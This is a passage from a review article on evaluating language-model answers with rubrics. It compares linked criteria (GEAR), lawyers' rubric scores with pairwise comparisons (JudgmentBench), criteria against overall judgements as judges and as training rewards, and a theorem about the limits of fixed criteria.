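Strict gates did worse than ignoring the links, probably because the judge's errors removed credit that answers had earned. This is also a reason to be cautious about vetoes, at least when the judge is as small as the 8-billion-parameter model that supplied the training scores.

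Other tests support the idea that the links themselves matter. On the medical test, GEAR scored 62.9, the plain sum scored 56.7, and GEAR with its links rearranged at random scored 55.8. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 72.9% of the cases where they had a preference.

GEAR still withholds a lot of credit that should count. In 300 human-labelled cases, it kept 65% of that credit, compared with 23% for strict gates. It kept only 27% by an automatic measure that used the judge's scores to decide when a prerequisite was met. It also can't represent alternatives, such as "compares the leaf to a kitchen or a factory", because its links can only reduce a score.

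Writing the condition into the criterion gives much of the benefit without the formula, as in "If the explanation suggests an experiment, it includes a safety warning." Lv and colleagues tried this with a plain sum, and the average over both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half the way to GEAR's 73.3.

### Lawyers' comparisons and lawyers' scores

All these methods assume that criteria are worth scoring. A judge could instead read two answers and say which is better. In EvalLM's small test, revised criteria beat this kind of overall judgement by only 1.4 percentage points. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference in favour of overall judgement.

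They took 30 tasks, such as drafting arguments against a brief, from a benchmark of commercial legal work. Legal experts had written and reviewed the criteria for these tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 produced answers at three quality levels (excellent, good and intermediate). The prompt set the level for six qualities together, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. Then 51 practising lawyers judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric or compared three in pairs.

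| | Rubric scores | Comparison in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgements that matched the intended order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The gap looks larger in the first row than in the second because the first row combines many judgements. Each pair of levels had about 17 comparisons per task. If each comparison has a 67% chance of being right and the lawyers decide independently, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time. A single lawyer's preference is much less reliable than 0.908 suggests.

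Length may explain much of the result. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues later had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons with a new, longer version of the lower-level answer. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer in 43.7% of these comparisons, down from 70.3%. If being longer helps an excellent answer as much as being shorter hurts it, balancing the lengths would give 57.0%, close to chance. But the drop may not be purely a bias towards length, because a longer legal analysis can cover more, so the new versions may also have been better.

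The rubric may also have been measuring something else. In about three quarters of the single-criterion comparisons, the answers at two levels got the same points. If a criterion is whether a memo covers a particular clause, two memos that both cover it get the same points even if one is more nuanced. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, objects that nobody had validated these criteria against graded answers. It adds that real answers differ in which issues they cover, and that rubrics are good at capturing those differences.

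Raising or lowering all six qualities together also favours an overall impression. Real work is often thorough but unclear, or precise but shallow. Yang and colleagues tested such mixed answers with model judges and still found an advantage for comparison, but they didn't repeat the test with lawyers.

The way points were combined mattered for one of the model judges, GPT-5.4. It gave the higher-level answers more points for meeting criteria but also deducted more for faults, and the two largely cancelled out. Without the deductions, its rubric scores followed the intended order much better. For the lawyers, removing deductions made little difference.

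*JudgmentBench* also changed two things at once. The lawyers who used criteria scored one answer at a time, and those who compared answers had no criteria, so we can't tell from the result which difference mattered. *SoK* describes a test on US law exams in which a judge that compared answers using the criteria did as well as one that scored each answer separately.

### Whether criteria beat an overall judgement

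In other tests, the answer depends mostly on the quality of the criteria. Qian and colleagues had GLM-4.7-Flash choose between answers with no criteria, with criteria written in one attempt, and with criteria from their full method. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on six sets of answer pairs:

| Test | No criteria | One attempt | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 63.1 | 58.6 | 64.3 |
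| RM-Bench, chat | 61.2 | 60.5 | 64.3 |
| RewardBench, chat | 87.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 58.1 | 64.5 | 68.2 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 52.9 | 56.3 | 55.6 |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 79.8 | 80.3 | 85.6 |

Quickly written criteria did worse than an overall judgement on three of the six tests. They helped on precise instructions, which suit a checklist, and did better there than the full method.

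Criteria also seem useful in training. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that checklists do better than reward models, which are trained to give each answer a single score. Shen and colleagues compared criteria with a judge's overall preference as the reward for two small models, then tested the models on BiGGen Bench:

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.9 | 67.0 |
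| Overall judgement | 78.5 | 66.3 |
| Unsplit criteria | 79.2 | 66.9 |
| Split criteria, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 |
| Split criteria, whitened weights | 82.8 | 71.1 |

BiGGen Bench scores answers with its own criteria, which may favour models trained on criteria. Even so, criteria that had not been split did only slightly better than an overall judgement, and the larger gains came from improving the criteria.

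Even where an overall preference is just as accurate, separate scores have the advantage of showing a developer what to fix.

### A theorem about fixed criteria

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, argue against using the same criteria for every request. They prove that for any finite set of criteria, there is some measure of quality that no weighted sum of those criteria can predict. Their method, also called CARMO, has a language model write new criteria for each request.

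The construction is short. Take any measure $X$ that isn't already a weighted sum of the criteria plus a constant, find the weighted sum that predicts it best, and keep what is left over:

$$R = X - (a_1c_1 + \dots + a_nc_n + b)$$

$c_1$ to $c_n$ are the criteria, and $a_1$ to $a_n$ and $b$ are the numbers that give the best prediction. The remainder $R$ is uncorrelated with every criterion, because otherwise changing the weights would improve the prediction. If $R$ is the true measure of quality, no weighted sum of the criteria predicts it better than guessing its average every time.

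For example, suppose four equally common explanations cover every combination of clear and accurate. Let $X$ be 1 for the explanation that is both and 0 for the others. The best weighted sum is 0.25 + 0.25 × clear + 0.25 × accurate:

| Clear | Accurate | $X$ | Best weighted sum | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

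The two criteria explain two thirds of the variation in $X$, a sensible measure of quality, and none of the variation in $R$. But nobody would want to measure quality with $R$, because it gives the same score to an explanation that is neither clear nor accurate as to one that is both. The proof relies on choosing the measure of quality after seeing the criteria, so that they fail to explain it. People instead start with a quality they care about and choose criteria they expect to follow it. Experiments that compare the scores with human judgements can test whether the criteria do so.

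Gupta and colleagues present their theorems as insight into how fixed criteria can fail, not as proof that such criteria perform badly in complex real settings. Chen and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as showing that fixed rubrics struggle to approximate complex measures of quality.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer the alternatives. An overall judgement gives each answer one score, which amounts to a single criterion, so some measure of quality is uncorrelated with it too. The same is true of CARMO's final score, however many new criteria the model writes to produce it. The practical reason to adapt criteria is that some suit only certain tasks. For example, "Mentions sunlight" is useful for judging explanations of photosynthesis but not cover letters.
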